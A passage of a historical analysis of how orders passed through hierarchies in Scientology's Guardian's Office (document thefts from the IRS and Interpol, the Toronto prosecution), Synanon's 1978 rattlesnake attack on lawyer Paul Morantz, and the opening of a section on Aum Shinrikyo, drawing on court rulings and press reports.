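The Guardian's Office had its world headquarters at Saint Hill Manor in Sussex, England, its American headquarters in Los Angeles, and local offices in Washington and some thirty other cities. Each office had an Information Bureau, which did the spying, and bureaus for public relations, law, finance and social coordination. Meisner joined in 1973 and spent that summer and autumn training in Los Angeles. He learned to work under a false identity, recruit agents, steal documents, and lay out and file memos correctly. His trainers insisted on strict respect for the chain of command. The Guardian's Office was close to the opposite of Weber's picture of a charismatic leader's staff as untrained people without ranks or fixed duties.

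| Person | Post | Part in the events |
|---|---|---|
| L. Ron Hubbard | Founder and leader | Overall supervisor of the office |
| Mary Sue Hubbard, his wife | Controller, also "Commodore Staff Guardian" | Supervised the office under him and received copies of stolen papers |
| Jane Kember | Guardian World-Wide, in Sussex | Ran the office from day to day and issued orders |
| Mo Budlong | Kember's deputy for information | Supervised the Information Bureaus around the world |
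| Henning Heldt | Head of the American offices | Passed on Kember's orders |
| Duke Snider, then Richard Weigand | Head of the American Information Bureau | Approved plans and reported results to Sussex |
| Gregory Willardson | Branch director under Snider and Weigand | Wrote a cover plan for stolen tax papers |
| Cindy Raymond | Collections Officer in Los Angeles | Chose an agent for the tax agency |
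| Michael Meisner | Head of information in Washington | Supervised agents and joined in burglaries |
| Mitchell Hermann | Meisner's immediate subordinate | Ran agents and bugged a meeting |
| Gerald Wolfe | Typist at the tax agency | Copied documents |

Heldt reported to Kember, Kember to Mary Sue Hubbard, and Mary Sue Hubbard to her husband. Every paper followed this chain. Its author typed the abbreviated title of each official who was to see it, such as "AGI DC" for Meisner, in the top corner. The officials initialled the paper, and often dated it, when it reached them. If the paper was a request for approval, which the office called "completed staff work", an official's initials meant he or she had reviewed and agreed to the plan.

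The most important papers were Guardian Orders. Each set out a programme's purpose and numbered targets, and named the bureau and official responsible for each target. Senior staff could draft these orders, but only L. Ron Hubbard, Mary Sue Hubbard and Kember could issue them. Officials applied the rule to cancellations too. In May 1976 Weigand asked to drop a target that called for replacing the agents at two tax offices, because he no longer saw a need for it. Heldt answered that Kember had approved the order and only she could cancel it. He also asked whether it would be prudent to have spare agents, in case somebody exposed the current ones.

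Officials in the Guardian's Office could see from an order's routing who had issued or approved it, at least as far up as Kember or Mary Sue Hubbard, whereas members at Rajneeshpuram could not check whether an order really came from the guru. Written orders also stayed in force when people changed posts, which they did often. Kember's order about Interpol, the international police organisation, was still pending in the files after two and a half years.

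### "I leave you to work out how"

On 21 November 1973 Kember wrote to Heldt by hand. The office already had some documents, which she described as "illegally obtained", indicating that Interpol's Washington bureau had been in touch with its counterparts in Paris, London and elsewhere. She believed there were police files on Hubbard in Washington. She told Heldt it was important to get them and added, "I leave you to work out how."

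On the scale of authorisation, this was an explicit order to get the files, with only a hint about the method. The hint was broad, because she had just told him how the office got the last batch.

Nobody planned anything for eight months after Kember's order. In July 1974 Snider referred to the order and told Meisner to prepare a "project", the office's word for a detailed plan. Meisner proposed infiltrating Interpol's American bureau, then in the Treasury building, and sent the draft to Los Angeles. Snider approved it by return mail, and Meisner gave the job to Hermann.

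The plan then stalled. In April 1975 Heldt sent Weigand Kember's letter with a note asking him to have the Information Bureau get the files. The Legal Bureau was already requesting them under the Freedom of Information Act, but Heldt thought this was too slow. Weigand replied on 2 May that work on the order "hasn't begun yet". That June, Kember repeated the demand in a formal programme order, instructing staff to use "infiltrators or clandestine agents". The following spring Meisner and others broke into a new Interpol liaison office at the Justice Department several times. They copied hundreds of pages, many on subjects such as Interpol's history and a planned symposium for the heads of police colleges.

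Meisner concluded that most of the papers he wanted were probably with Nathan Dodell, a government lawyer at the federal courthouse in Washington who was defending lawsuits that Scientology had brought. *United States of America v. Henning Heldt and Duke Snider* (1981), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in the case, describes how Wolfe went there in his lunch hour and took a set of keys from the desk of Dodell's secretary. He and Meisner had a locksmith copy four of them, then dropped the originals in the corridor so she would think they had fallen out of her purse. On the night of 21 May 1976 the two men signed in at a law library next to Dodell's office, let themselves in with a copied key and found the Interpol file.

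Carrying out Kember's wish had taken exactly thirty months. The system had kept the task active through several changes of staff, but it had not sped up the work. The break-in also led the FBI to the Guardian's Office, because the night librarian had noticed two men using the government's photocopier.

### The infiltration of the Internal Revenue Service

The office moved much faster against the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. Scientology churches were fighting the IRS over whether they were exempt from tax, and the IRS was auditing some of them. In the late summer of 1974 Raymond told Meisner to recruit a loyal Scientologist to get a job at the IRS in Washington and take every document about Scientology, including papers on lawsuits in progress. Meisner and Hermann interviewed candidates for several weeks without success. In September Raymond told them she had chosen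 Wolfe. He reached Washington in October and started work at the IRS as a clerk-typist on 18 November.

Kember issued the governing order, Guardian Order 1361, on 21 October 1974. By then Raymond had already picked the agent.

| Target | What Kember ordered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | Put an agent in the Los Angeles tax office and get its intelligence and audit files | Staff obtained documents there by covert means |
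| 6 | Devise a cover story so that the public relations staff could use the papers | Willardson wrote "Project Horn" in April 1975 |
| 10 | Put an agent in the IRS in Washington "immediately" and get its files | Wolfe started work four weeks later |
| 16–17 | Find the right offices in the Justice Department's Tax Division, infiltrate them and get the files | Wolfe copied twelve files on three Saturdays in May 1975 |
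| 20, 22 | Find and infiltrate the agency's London office | An official in Sussex reported in March 1976 that staff had "handled" it |

The D.C. Circuit gives a different sequence, in which Guardian Order 1361 dates from "early 1974" and led to the decision to plant an agent. But that passage summarises what Meisner told investigators in 1977, and he seems to have been vague about dates. It also says he and Wolfe made false identity cards in March 1975, although the card the FBI confiscated from Meisner had an issue date of 15 March 1976. The Stipulation is more likely to be right because it takes its date from copies of the order itself.

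The sequence leaves it unclear whose idea the operation was. Kember may have approved the plan in an earlier message, and she ordered a similar infiltration of the Coast Guard at about the same time. Alternatively, Raymond or somebody near her may have started the operation before Kember's order made it official. A signed order proves that the signer authorised the act, but the idea may have come from a subordinate.

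To show Wolfe how easy it was to take documents, Hermann and Meisner stayed in the IRS building until after seven one evening in early December 1974, took a file on Scientology from an unattended office, copied it at their own office and returned it the next day. Wolfe soon developed his own methods. One attorney's suite had a second door, blocked by a table, and he unlocked it during the day so that he could come back at night or at the weekend. He copied her papers on IRS machines and gave the copies to Meisner at a restaurant in Virginia. Meisner numbered the pages, underlined what he thought was important, and typed a summary for his superiors in Los Angeles, with a copy to Mary Sue Hubbard.

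The office also bugged a meeting on 1 November 1974 at which senior tax officials discussed Scientology's churches. Scientology's lawyers had learned of the meeting in advance. That morning Hermann plugged an ordinary electrical outlet containing a transmitter into the wall of the conference room. He and two colleagues then sat in a car outside the museum opposite and recorded the discussion from the FM radio. Snider warned Budlong that the transcript could do great damage in enemy hands, given new federal laws and the mood of judges after Watergate, so the office put it into code. FBI agents later found the coded transcripts and the key in the same filing cabinet.

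By the spring of 1975 Wolfe had copied a stack of paper about ten feet high, and the Washington staff were sending it on without summaries because they could not keep up. Willardson asked for money from Sussex to process a backlog of 15,000 documents. One of his purchase orders, for a week's supplies, was for $3,141.20. In September he proposed commendations and awards for the staff who had dealt with the backlog. Kember approved them but asked him to keep the list confidential because it named members of the Information Bureau. Hermann later proposed rewarding Meisner, who had committed burglary for the office, with three advanced courses of auditing, Scientology's form of spiritual counselling.

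Project Horn was meant to hide Scientology's theft of tax papers. If Scientology alone published stolen papers, anyone could guess who had taken them, so Willardson told Meisner to steal papers about other organisations too, along with blank IRS stationery. Staff would then send each organisation its own file with a letter from an invented IRS employee with a grudge. Wolfe took papers on Bob Jones University and the Unification Church. Kember called the plan "a really bright idea".

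The office kept such detailed records partly because its managers wanted proof that staff had followed orders. In January 1975 Hermann wrote a note attesting that he had "placed" and was "running" an agent at the IRS, and attached documents as evidence. A superior thousands of miles away could hardly have supervised him without such reports, but the note was just as useful to a prosecutor.

Some of the papers also show that the staff knew they were committing crimes. In May 1975 Willardson looked up how breaking and entering differs from unlawful entry, and wrote to headquarters that the distinction hardly mattered, because much of the bureau's successful work was second-degree burglary, a felony. He routed the letter through Weigand, Heldt, Kember and Budlong. Agents in Los Angeles also found a letter from that September about the Justice Department target, which Raymond had headed "CONFIDENTIAL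 -SHRED WHEN FINISHED".

Mary Sue Hubbard wrote more carefully. On 27 May 1975 she told Kember and Heldt that the strategy against the IRS was to use "any method at our disposal" to win non-profit status, and to play for time. By itself this could mean hard-fought litigation, but she knew her staff took it to include collecting documents under Guardian Order 1361. She had been receiving Meisner's summaries for months, and Heldt reported to her on 18 June that the Information Bureau's main contribution was to finish that collection.

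### The cover-up and the American verdicts

Meisner and Wolfe returned to the courthouse on 28 May and 11 June 1976. By the second visit, FBI agents had asked the librarian to call if the men came back, and two agents confronted them in the library. Both men showed IRS identity cards in false names, which they had made one night in the IRS identification room. The agents kept Meisner's card and let both men go. On 30 June, one of the agents happened to meet Wolfe in a corridor at the IRS and arrested him.

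Wolfe told a prosecutor a prepared story. He said he had met a law student called John Foster in a Georgetown bar and asked him for lessons in legal research. They had gone to the library for that, he said, and had made the false cards as a drunken prank. The prosecutor told him he did not believe it. At about the same time, prosecutors learned of Scientology papers from two California lawsuits that pointed to a plan to infiltrate government offices. Scientology's lawyers there called the plan a "misguided fantasy of someone".

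The government offered Wolfe a misdemeanour plea if he told the truth about who had sent him. Around April 1977 he suddenly refused, changed lawyers and agreed to plead guilty to a felony. His only gain was that he would not have to name anyone. The prosecutor told the court that he was puzzled. On 10 June a judge gave Wolfe two years' probation and 100 hours of community service. The same day Wolfe repeated the story of the law student to a grand jury, and officials of the Guardian's Office then questioned him about his testimony.

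Meisner was harder to manage. He disappeared from Washington soon after the FBI agents stopped him, and the office gave him a national post in the Information Bureau, which he held until August 1976. A court issued a warrant for his arrest on 5 August. The office hid him, gave investigators false handwriting samples, and eventually put him under guard. He escaped once before leaving for good. On 20 June 1977, ten days after Wolfe's sentencing, he called a prosecutor while in California and offered to surrender. The searches in Los Angeles followed less than three weeks later.

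By then the office had begun to remove evidence. A general order of 25 March 1977 set up a programme called "Red Box", whose main purpose, according to the D.C. Circuit, was to hide or destroy written proof that Mary Sue Hubbard and L. Ron Hubbard had taken part in anything illegal. Staff were not thorough. In July agents found Kember's letter on Interpol in Willardson's office and the papers on Mary Sue Hubbard's tax strategy in Heldt's. But nobody can know what staff had already removed. If they started with the most damaging papers about the Hubbards, the surviving files would understate what the couple knew.

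The defendants failed to get the seized papers excluded and then avoided a full trial. They asked Judge Richey to enforce an agreement with the government under which he would find each of them guilty on one count, based on the Stipulation. He did so over the government's objection. He found Mary Sue Hubbard, Heldt, Snider, Weigand, Willardson and Wolfe guilty of conspiracy to obstruct justice, Hermann guilty of conspiracy to burgle government offices and steal documents, and Sharon Thomas, an agent who had worked as a secretary at the Justice Department, guilty of misdemeanour theft. Raymond is not on the appeal opinion's list of these verdicts, although she was one of the nine who appealed. Richey sentenced the defendants on 6 and 7 December 1979, and the appeal court affirmed his judgment in 1981.

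Mary Sue Hubbard was therefore convicted for the cover-up, not the burglaries. The agreement limited each defendant to one count, so this doesn't mean the evidence on the thefts was weak. She argued on appeal that the court should have given Kember immunity so Kember could testify in her favour. The judges rejected this, but Kember later testified for the defence in another case, in Toronto.

### The "renegade" defence in Toronto

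The Canadian operations began in the summer of 1973, when Bryan Levman, who ran the Guardian's Office in Canada, visited Sussex and Kember told him to get files from the Ontario Provincial Police, the province's Ministry of the Attorney General and Toronto's city police. In April 1974 police arrested two Scientologists as they tried to break into a law firm. Levman had ordered the break-in, and he lied under oath when asked whether he knew one of the men. Kember then forbade further break-ins in Canada and told Levman to plant trusted Scientologists in the agencies instead. She probably did not object to burglary itself, since her staff in Washington were committing burglaries by the end of the year and she congratulated them on the results.

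One agent, Janice Wheeler, became a secretary at the ministry. She once handed a file to her superior in the office bathroom for copying. Another, Cynthia Bake, got a clerk's job in the provincial police's intelligence branch. She found nothing about Scientology, took a paper that mentioned the "Moonies" and later resigned. In June 1992 a jury convicted the Church of Scientology of Toronto, as a corporation, of two counts of breach of trust over these agents. It also convicted Jacqueline Matz, who had supervised them. The judge fined the church $250,000 and Matz $5,000. The jury acquitted both on three similar counts, and seven counts of theft had failed earlier because the judge excluded the evidence for them.

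According to the Court of Appeal for Ontario's *Her Majesty the Queen v. Church of Scientology of Toronto* (1997), the church argued that it was not responsible for "renegade members" in the Guardian's Office who had broken Scientology's own rules. It also said that the Guardian's Office in England had assigned the information gathering through a separate corporation, and that the Toronto church had known nothing about it. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if headquarters assigned the work, the people who did it in Toronto were obeying their superiors rather than acting as renegades.

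Kember, the head of the Guardian's Office, admitted in her testimony that she had authorised the illegal acts in Toronto, but said that in doing so she had abused Scientology's doctrine and the mandate Hubbard gave her. Hubbard set out that mandate in a policy letter of 1 March 1966, "The Guardian", which gave the office the job of finding out about possible enemies in advance. She also said that the office had power over the local church and kept its activities secret from it, and that the church could not authorise the office to commit crimes.

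Kember admitted what the documents already proved, and her admission protected the church and its founder, but it also gave up any claim that her subordinates had acted without orders. The five main witnesses against the church had interests of their own. All were former members with immunity from prosecution, and most had been senior officials in the illegal work. The judge warned the jury to treat their testimony with care, but also pointed to outside evidence that supported parts of it. For example, a government lawyer confirmed that the ministry had been handling the two matters that one witness remembered from a stolen file.

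Canadian prosecutors replied that the Toronto church had two lines of management, both part of the church. One, under an executive director, delivered courses and counselling. The other, the Guardian's Office, could give the first line orders about security. It recruited its Toronto staff from the local church, which also collected the money that funded it.

The outcome depended on Canada's identification doctrine. A corporation has no mind, so courts treat the acts and intentions of its "directing mind", whoever actually runs it, as the corporation's own. The corporation is guilty if the directing mind acted within their assigned area of work, was not wholly defrauding the corporation, and either intended to benefit it at least partly or did benefit it.

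On appeal, the church relied on *The Rhone*, a newer Supreme Court case about a tugboat captain, which said that a directing mind must have authority to design corporate policy, not just carry it out. The church argued that Levman and his colleagues only carried out what Kember decided in England. Justice Rosenberg, who wrote the appeal judgment, answered that *The Rhone* concerned companies whose boards delegate power to employees, whereas the Toronto church's board had none to delegate. The Guardian's Office chose the directors, who had to sign undated letters of resignation. The executive director and the head of the local Guardian's Office held real control, and if they did not count as directing minds, the corporation would have none. Rosenberg added that even if *The Rhone* did apply, the Guardian's Office held whatever authority the church had over information-gathering.

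The judge readily found the other conditions met. Hubbard's policy letter had assigned intelligence work to the Guardian's Office, and the jury had found that the office in Toronto was part of the Toronto church. The staff who ran the agents did not benefit personally and were trying to protect the church from people they considered its enemies. The court upheld the convictions and the fines.

The judges were also unimpressed by the church's claim of remorse. From 1981, senior Scientologists removed officials of the Guardian's Office, made some of them confess in writing and reorganised the church. The Court of Appeal for Ontario gave the church some credit for the removals and the reorganisation. But the church told the authorities nothing until after police had seized its files in March 1983, and it then offered to help prosecute the individuals. The paper trail was also useful to the church,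 because records of who ordered what make it easier to hand over the people who signed them.

### What ties Hubbard to the orders

The Toronto judges had to decide whether a local corporation was guilty, which didn't depend on whether Hubbard knew about the thefts. The renegade account could fail as a legal defence and still be true of Hubbard, if his wife and Kember had hidden the thefts from him.

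Mary Sue Hubbard, at least, cannot have been deceived, because she approved, in her own handwriting, a proposal whose meaning she understood. On 2 March 1976 Raymond proposed a new order to obtain, by covert means, files that the government would not release under the Freedom of Information Act, and presented it as a supplement to the existing Snow White programme. Willardson, Weigand, Heldt and Budlong approved it. Mary Sue Hubbard signed it on 27 March, with a note that it "aligns with what Bur I. has been doing beautifully", and Kember issued the order the same day. Raymond later attached a list of 136 agencies to infiltrate.

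The evidence about her husband is less direct. The Stipulation calls him the overall supervisor of the Guardian's Office "by virtue of his role as the founder", which describes his position rather than his actions. He was one of three people who could issue Guardian Orders, but Kember issued the main ones on the IRS and Interpol.

The closest link is an order Hubbard issued himself. Officials knew it as Guardian Order 261175, and the number appears to be a date, 26 November 1975. The order's first target led to an "Early Warning System" for lawsuits and subpoenas against the Hubbards, which Kember issued nine days after that date. Heldt and Weigand wrote the detailed version, telling staff to put agents in the offices of federal prosecutors in Washington and Los Angeles and in the IRS branch examining Hubbard's own taxes. Hubbard evidently wanted warning of legal trouble. Whether he also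 asked for spies, or left the means to Heldt and Weigand as Kember had once left them to Heldt, depends on the wording of his target.

The operation also served Hubbard personally. In April 1976, after the Hubbards learned that the IRS was auditing them, Hermann told Meisner to get the file. Meisner and Wolfe went to the auditor's office that month with a false card, and a cleaner let them in. Meisner's four summaries went to Los Angeles, with copies to Mary Sue Hubbard.

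Prosecutors named Hubbard in the case but did not charge him, most likely because they could not prove what he knew. The D.C. Circuit cited Red Box, which was aimed at papers about Hubbard, to illustrate how hard it was for the government to prove even the defendants' knowledge and intent. The person who put the Stipulation online guessed that prosecutors had spared Hubbard in exchange for an easy conviction of the others. The appeal court's account contains no evidence for this, and the government's objection to enforcing the agreement counts against it.

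L. Ron Hubbard probably knew a good deal about the thefts. Mary Sue Hubbard reported directly to him, shared his tax problem and was receiving stolen papers about it, so it would be strange if she had told him nothing. But she was the last link in the chain to him, much as Sheela was to Rajneesh in Oregon. The routing marks record who saw each memo on its way up to her, but she and her husband could then discuss it in person without leaving a record.

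## Synanon and the 1978 attack on Paul Morantz

Charles Dederich, who founded the drug-rehabilitation group Synanon in California in 1958, let his staff tape much of what he said and broadcast it to his followers. On tapes that police later seized, he talked about maiming lawyers who opposed him. In October 1978 two members of Synanon put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had won a judgment against the group three weeks earlier.

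### From the Game to the Imperial Marines

Dederich, a recovering alcoholic, opened Synanon as a home for addicts in Santa Monica. Its central ritual was the Game, a kind of group therapy in which members shouted abuse at one another. Goffard (2024), in *A cult targeted a crusading L.A. lawyer. The weapon*, quotes Dederich's rule that anything was allowed "short of physical violence or threats of physical violence". Many members swore that Synanon had saved them from addiction, and it grew into a multimillion-dollar business.

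In February 1976 Dederich decided to shed the less committed members, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Synanon Church*, and by March 1978 Synanon had fewer than 1,000 members. He also pushed for mass vasectomies and spouse swapping. Many people left over the vasectomies, and those who stayed had already shown that they would give up a great deal because he told them to. Lance Kenton, whose father, the jazz musician Stan Kenton, had sent him to Synanon at 11, agreed to a vasectomy just after he turned 18.

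Kenton also joined the Imperial Marines, a private security force that Dederich set up in the 1970s. Recruits trained for three months, and a prosecutor later described the force as a paramilitary unit with skills in martial arts, weapons and high-speed car chases. Kenton said the group needed it because outsiders were attacking members all the time. But former members, according to the news agency UPI (1997), described stockpiles of guns and revenge attacks on lists of enemies and "splittees", the group's word for people who had left.

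Synanon's attacks clearly began well before the snake. Time's *The Snake in the Mailbox*, a report from October 1978, describes several recent cases. On 21 September two men severely beat Phillip Ritter, who had fought his wife, a Synanon member, for custody of their child. Jack Hurst, a former president of Synanon, called this the group's usual method, down to the baseball bats and doctored licence plates. Two men with cropped hair had also visited the apartment building of Patricia Lynch, a television producer who had filmed a report on Synanon, and asked tenants about her habits and the layout of her apartment. Morantz, who was not a neutral witness, later said 80 people had been attacked in four years, in an interview published in *The Lawyer Synanon Tried to Kill* (Santos, 2012).

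### What Dederich said, and who heard it

Police seized 13 tapes from Synanon's compound at Badger, in central California. On them, Dederich said that the group's religious posture was "Don't mess with us", and that people who did could end up dead. "I'm quite willing to break some lawyer's legs," he said, and then threatened the lawyer's wife and child. His exact words are slightly uncertain even though they were taped. Goffard reports that Dederich threatened to cut off the child's arm, but the Los Angeles Times' *Charles Dederich Sr., Synanon Founder, Dies* reports that it was an ear.

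Synanon recorded and broadcast what its leader, Charles Dederich, said. *Synanon Foundation, Inc. v. Bernstein* (1986), a civil ruling by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, describes morning meetings called "Think Tables", where Dederich often set out new directions for the organisation. Staff taped and summarised the discussions, and kept an archive of 10,000 tapes. His talks, live or recorded, were also a major part of the programming on the "wire", an internal broadcasting network. Oxygen's *Synanon Leader Charles Dederich Wanted Revenge* describes the wire as a low-power FM station that carried his teachings to several Synanon facilities.

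Synanon members could therefore hear for themselves what Dederich thought of his enemies, whereas most people at Rajneeshpuram had to rely on Sheela's account of their leader's views. Synanon members did not depend on any one lieutenant to learn Dederich's general wishes, although a lieutenant could still have passed on a particular instruction in private.

After the press obtained and played the tapes, a Synanon lawyer said that Dederich was "a sick old man" who exaggerated and did not mean it. This defense had some basis, since members were used to shouting things in the Game that they did not mean. But the Game's rules prohibited threats of violence, and members knew that Dederich set policy at the Think Tables. Anyone who heard him talk there about breaking legs would have had some reason to take him literally.

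### The snake in the mailbox

Morantz became Synanon's enemy by representing a man named Winn, whose wife had gone to Synanon. Members shaved her head and refused to let her leave, according to *Paul Morantz, Lawyer Who Campaigned Against Cults, Dies at 77*, an obituary reposted by the Cult Education Institute. Morantz negotiated her release and then sued on the couple's behalf. Dederich refused to answer questions under oath, and the court awarded the couple $300,000. By then Morantz expected an attack. He had bought a shotgun and regularly checked under his car for bombs.

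On 10 October 1978 Morantz came home from a meeting with police officers about Synanon and saw what he took for a package behind the grille of his mail slot. When he reached for it, a 4½-foot rattlesnake bit his left hand. Somebody had removed the rattles, so he had no warning. A neighbour tied a tourniquet, which probably saved his life.

A neighbour had also seen two men hurriedly put something in the mail slot and drive away in a green sedan, and had written down the plate number. Police traced the car to Badger and found Kenton's fingerprint on its window. Two days after the attack they arrested Kenton, then 20, and Joseph Musico, 28, a combat veteran who also belonged to the Imperial Marines. Dan Garrett, a lawyer for Synanon, told Time that the group had played no part in the attack.

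### Who chose the target, the men and the car

The choice of Morantz as a target can be traced, at least loosely, to Dederich. The federal appeals court ruling in Synanon's tax case, *Synanon Church, Appellant, v. United States of America* (D.C. Circuit, 1987), lists the titles of some of the tapes that staff later destroyed, including "CED Intends to Destroy Attorney Morantz" (CED was Dederich). The title shows that Dederich had singled Morantz out, but "destroy" could have meant defeating him in court. Morantz said people had told him he was on an enemies list. Kenton told Goffard that Synanon had no hit list, only an informal list of people who meant it harm.

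Nobody has established who chose Kenton and Musico, or whether anyone did. Kenton was good with snakes, which would have made him an obvious candidate, but the snake could equally have been his own idea. Morantz said that the Imperial Marines' chain of command ran through Synanon's legal department. If he was right, a lawyer or someone close to the lawyers probably gave the two men the job. But he gave no evidence for this in the interview, and the courts that later investigated the legal department were examining its handling of tapes.

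The car belonged to Synanon, and the group's checkout log helped incriminate the two men. A log of this kind cannot show who sent them.

The odometer showed 1,000 miles for the week of the attack. Goffard calls this the distance of a round trip to Morantz's street, but Badger is less than 250 miles from Pacific Palisades by road, so the car could have made the round trip twice. The men may have made an earlier trip to find the house, or the extra miles may have come from ordinary errands.

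How the men got Morantz's address is unknown. The visit to Lynch's building suggests that Synanon members knew how to scout a critic's home, and anyone could have followed Morantz, a practising lawyer, from a courthouse.

The attack took planning, because someone had to catch or buy a snake, remove its rattles and carry it several hours by car. But Kenton and Musico carelessly drove a traceable car to the house in view of a neighbour, whereas the men who beat Ritter had reportedly altered their licence plates. Such carelessness would fit two men working with little supervision, though people with careful superiors make mistakes too.

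### The pleas

Prosecutors used the tape about breaking lawyers' legs at Dederich's seven-week preliminary hearing in 1979. A defence lawyer suggested that Morantz had planted the snake himself, either to draw attention to his campaign or to take revenge on a postal worker.

In July 1980 Dederich, Kenton and Musico pleaded no contest, which let the court convict them without an admission of guilt. The court convicted Dederich of conspiracy to commit murder and solicitation to commit kidnapping and assault. UPI (1982) corrected its report that he had pleaded no contest to placing the snake, because prosecutors never charged him with that.

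That September a judge gave Dederich five years' probation, fined him $10,000 and ordered him to cut his ties with Synanon, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (1)* (1980) reported at the time. The UPI correction also says he went to jail, and his Los Angeles Times obituary gives the fine as $5,000, but both are probably mistakes. On 21 November the same court sentenced Kenton and Musico to a year in jail and three years' probation, according to UPI (1980). Morantz had not asked for long sentences because he regarded the two men as victims of Dederich's manipulation.

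A conspiracy requires an agreement, so on paper Dederich's conviction means he agreed with someone that Morantz should be killed. But because of his plea, prosecutors never had to prove this at trial, and Dederich avoided prison. Kenton said he accepted his deal because he faced life in prison, and an innocent man might well have taken either deal.

### How staff destroyed the tapes

Most of what is known about the missing tapes comes from a property dispute. In April 1978 Synanon agreed to buy an apartment building in Washington for $5.6 million. Members moved in that May and decided to leave in June, after zoning trouble, a television series about Synanon's violence, and a scuffle that led police to charge Dederich with assaulting a newspaper photographer. Synanon then sued to get its deposit back. The building's owners asked for tapes, partly to show that Synanon was violent.

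Two former residents testified about what happened to those tapes. George Farnsworth had run the archive's computer system, and Bette Fleishman had erased tapes herself. They said that in October 1978 Garrett, the archivist Steve Simon and another resident spent two weeks in a trailer listening to recordings. Simon told Fleishman that incriminating ones were destroyed in that period. In November tapes were flown to another site, where Simon had them burned. In December Phillip Bourdette, who later succeeded Garrett as general counsel, ordered members to give the legal department every tape and summary in circulation.

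The archive also had a computer index, which Simon considered dangerous because it let outsiders ask for tapes by subject. Farnsworth deleted about 180 topic references on Simon's instructions and burned the evidence of the deletions. Uneasy, he asked Bourdette whether this was legal. Bourdette said it was, as long as nobody had yet requested the items in a lawsuit, and added that Simon was not acting on his own.

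In January 1980 Garrett told a judge, through his lawyer, that no index had ever existed. The judge relied on this and narrowed the owners' requests. The next month Fleishman started work in the archive with a list of "sensitive" subjects. She logged the passages that matched it, and Simon, Bourdette's wife and another Synanon lawyer decided what to erase. Fleishman estimated that they wiped more than 100 tapes. They relabeled others so Synanon could avoid producing them.

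Judge Leonard Braman heard eleven days of evidence and believed both witnesses. Synanon contradicted little of what they said, and on key points Bourdette invoked his right not to incriminate himself. Braman dismissed Synanon's suit in 1983. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in 1986 on the ground that Synanon's executives and lawyers had committed fraud on the court. In a separate statement, Judge Mack objected that tapes about violence and sex had little to do with the sale of a building. She did not doubt that staff had destroyed them, and traced the scheme to a 1978 case against Dederich in which the group's violence was the main issue.

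Synanon then lost its tax case over the same tapes. The IRS had revoked its tax exemption for 1977 and 1978, and Synanon sued to recover it. A federal judge dismissed the suit because Synanon had destroyed the tapes, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 1987. The appeals court noted that when a party destroys evidence on purpose, a court may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party. Other titles on the appeals court's list included "People Should Be Terrified of Synanon" and "Holy War: CED Awaits the Sound of Cracking Bone".

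This inference is fair against Synanon as an organisation, but it is weaker evidence of Dederich's part in the snake attack. If Morantz was right that the Imperial Marines answered to the legal department, the department's staff had their own reasons to destroy records. The lost tapes could have shown Dederich ordering an attack on Morantz, or just more of the same ranting. As with Scientology's Red Box programme, the destruction removed records that could have helped show what the leader ordered.

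A grand jury later indicted nine people on 22 counts of conspiracy, obstruction of justice and perjury, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States v. Benjamin* (1985). Garrett, Bourdette and Simon were among them.

### An order or a rant

Dederich may have ordered the attack and phrased the order as a rant so that he could later claim it was bluster. Or he may only have been ranting, and followers who were trying to do what they thought he wanted took it as an order.

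Dederich does not seem to have been trying to preserve deniability, since he made his threats on tape in an organisation that broadcast his talks and indexed them by subject. The best-known passage is worded as a threat to an outsider, an opposing lawyer whom he dares to "try me", and it names no follower, victim or date. Drinking had also affected him badly, and he was too drunk to walk when police came to arrest him. In that state he could still make threats on tape, but he was less likely to have worked out the details of an attack 200 miles away.

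The attack is also hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding by two excited followers. Many people heard the broadcasts, and the two attackers belonged to a force that Dederich had created and Synanon had trained. People connected with the group had been attacking its critics for some time, so Dederich had every chance to learn that some of his listeners took such talk seriously, but there is no sign that he told them to stop.

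Morantz questioned Dederich under oath in late 1981. Dederich said that strokes had wrecked his memory. When Morantz asked whether he had pitched the idea that Synanon needed protection from hostile forces, he answered, "I probably did," and compared it to telling children that the boogeyman would get them. He was admitting that he spread fear on purpose, but not that he sent anyone to Morantz's house.

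On the surviving tapes, Dederich made it clear that he wanted hostile lawyers hurt, but left open who would do it and how. His conviction implies that he did more than this, and he may well have approved the attack in a conversation that nobody taped. It is also quite possible that a lieutenant or the two attackers chose the snake, and that he heard about it afterwards.

Kenton has leaned towards this last account. He told Goffard that some people were probably "proactive" and did things Dederich "didn't necessarily know about". But he was describing Synanon's violence in general, and he still speaks of the group with affection, so his remarks do not clear Dederich. Kenton probably knows who, if anyone, sent him to Pacific Palisades, but he told Goffard that he had taken responsibility and saw "no reason to discuss it".

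## Aum Shinrikyo's ministries and the Tokyo subway attack

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains. Courts identified the men who carried the sarin and the men who drove them, whereas nobody has established who chose the two men who put a snake in Paul Morantz's mailbox. The argument in the Aum case was about the role of the movement's founder, Shoko Asahara, whose lawyers said his disciples had acted on their own initiative.

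Japan's Ministry of Justice puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. The Tokyo District Court convicted Asahara over 12 deaths and only 14 serious injuries. The injury count in the conviction is so low at least partly because prosecutors had cut injuries from the indictment to speed up the trial, according to The Japan Times' *Chronology of Aum developments* (2004).

Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, was a nearly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The most committed cut off their families, gave Aum everything they owned and lived in its compounds. Much of the inside story comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues' interviews with them, reported in *オウム真理教* (2012). This is the Japanese edition of a report that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington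 research institute, first published in 2011.

### A movement with twenty ministries

By 1994 Aum had organised its leadership like a national government, with twenty ministries and agencies. They included Finance, Justice and Foreign Affairs, as well as an agency for new followers and a Ministry of Vehicles. Asahara's wife ran the Ministry of Posts, his lover Hisako Ishii ran Finance, and his third daughter headed his secretariat. The judgment against Asahara published by Courts of Japan dates his marriage to the daughter's mother to January 1978, so the daughter was in her mid-teens at most.

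The ministries may have been intended as a future government. The court found that Asahara planned to destroy Tokyo with sarin and create a nation ruled by Aum, according to WWRN's *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*.

| Disciple | Ministry | Part in Aum's crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Hideo Murai | Science and Technology | Helped kill a member who wanted to leave, and had authority over the weapons chemists |
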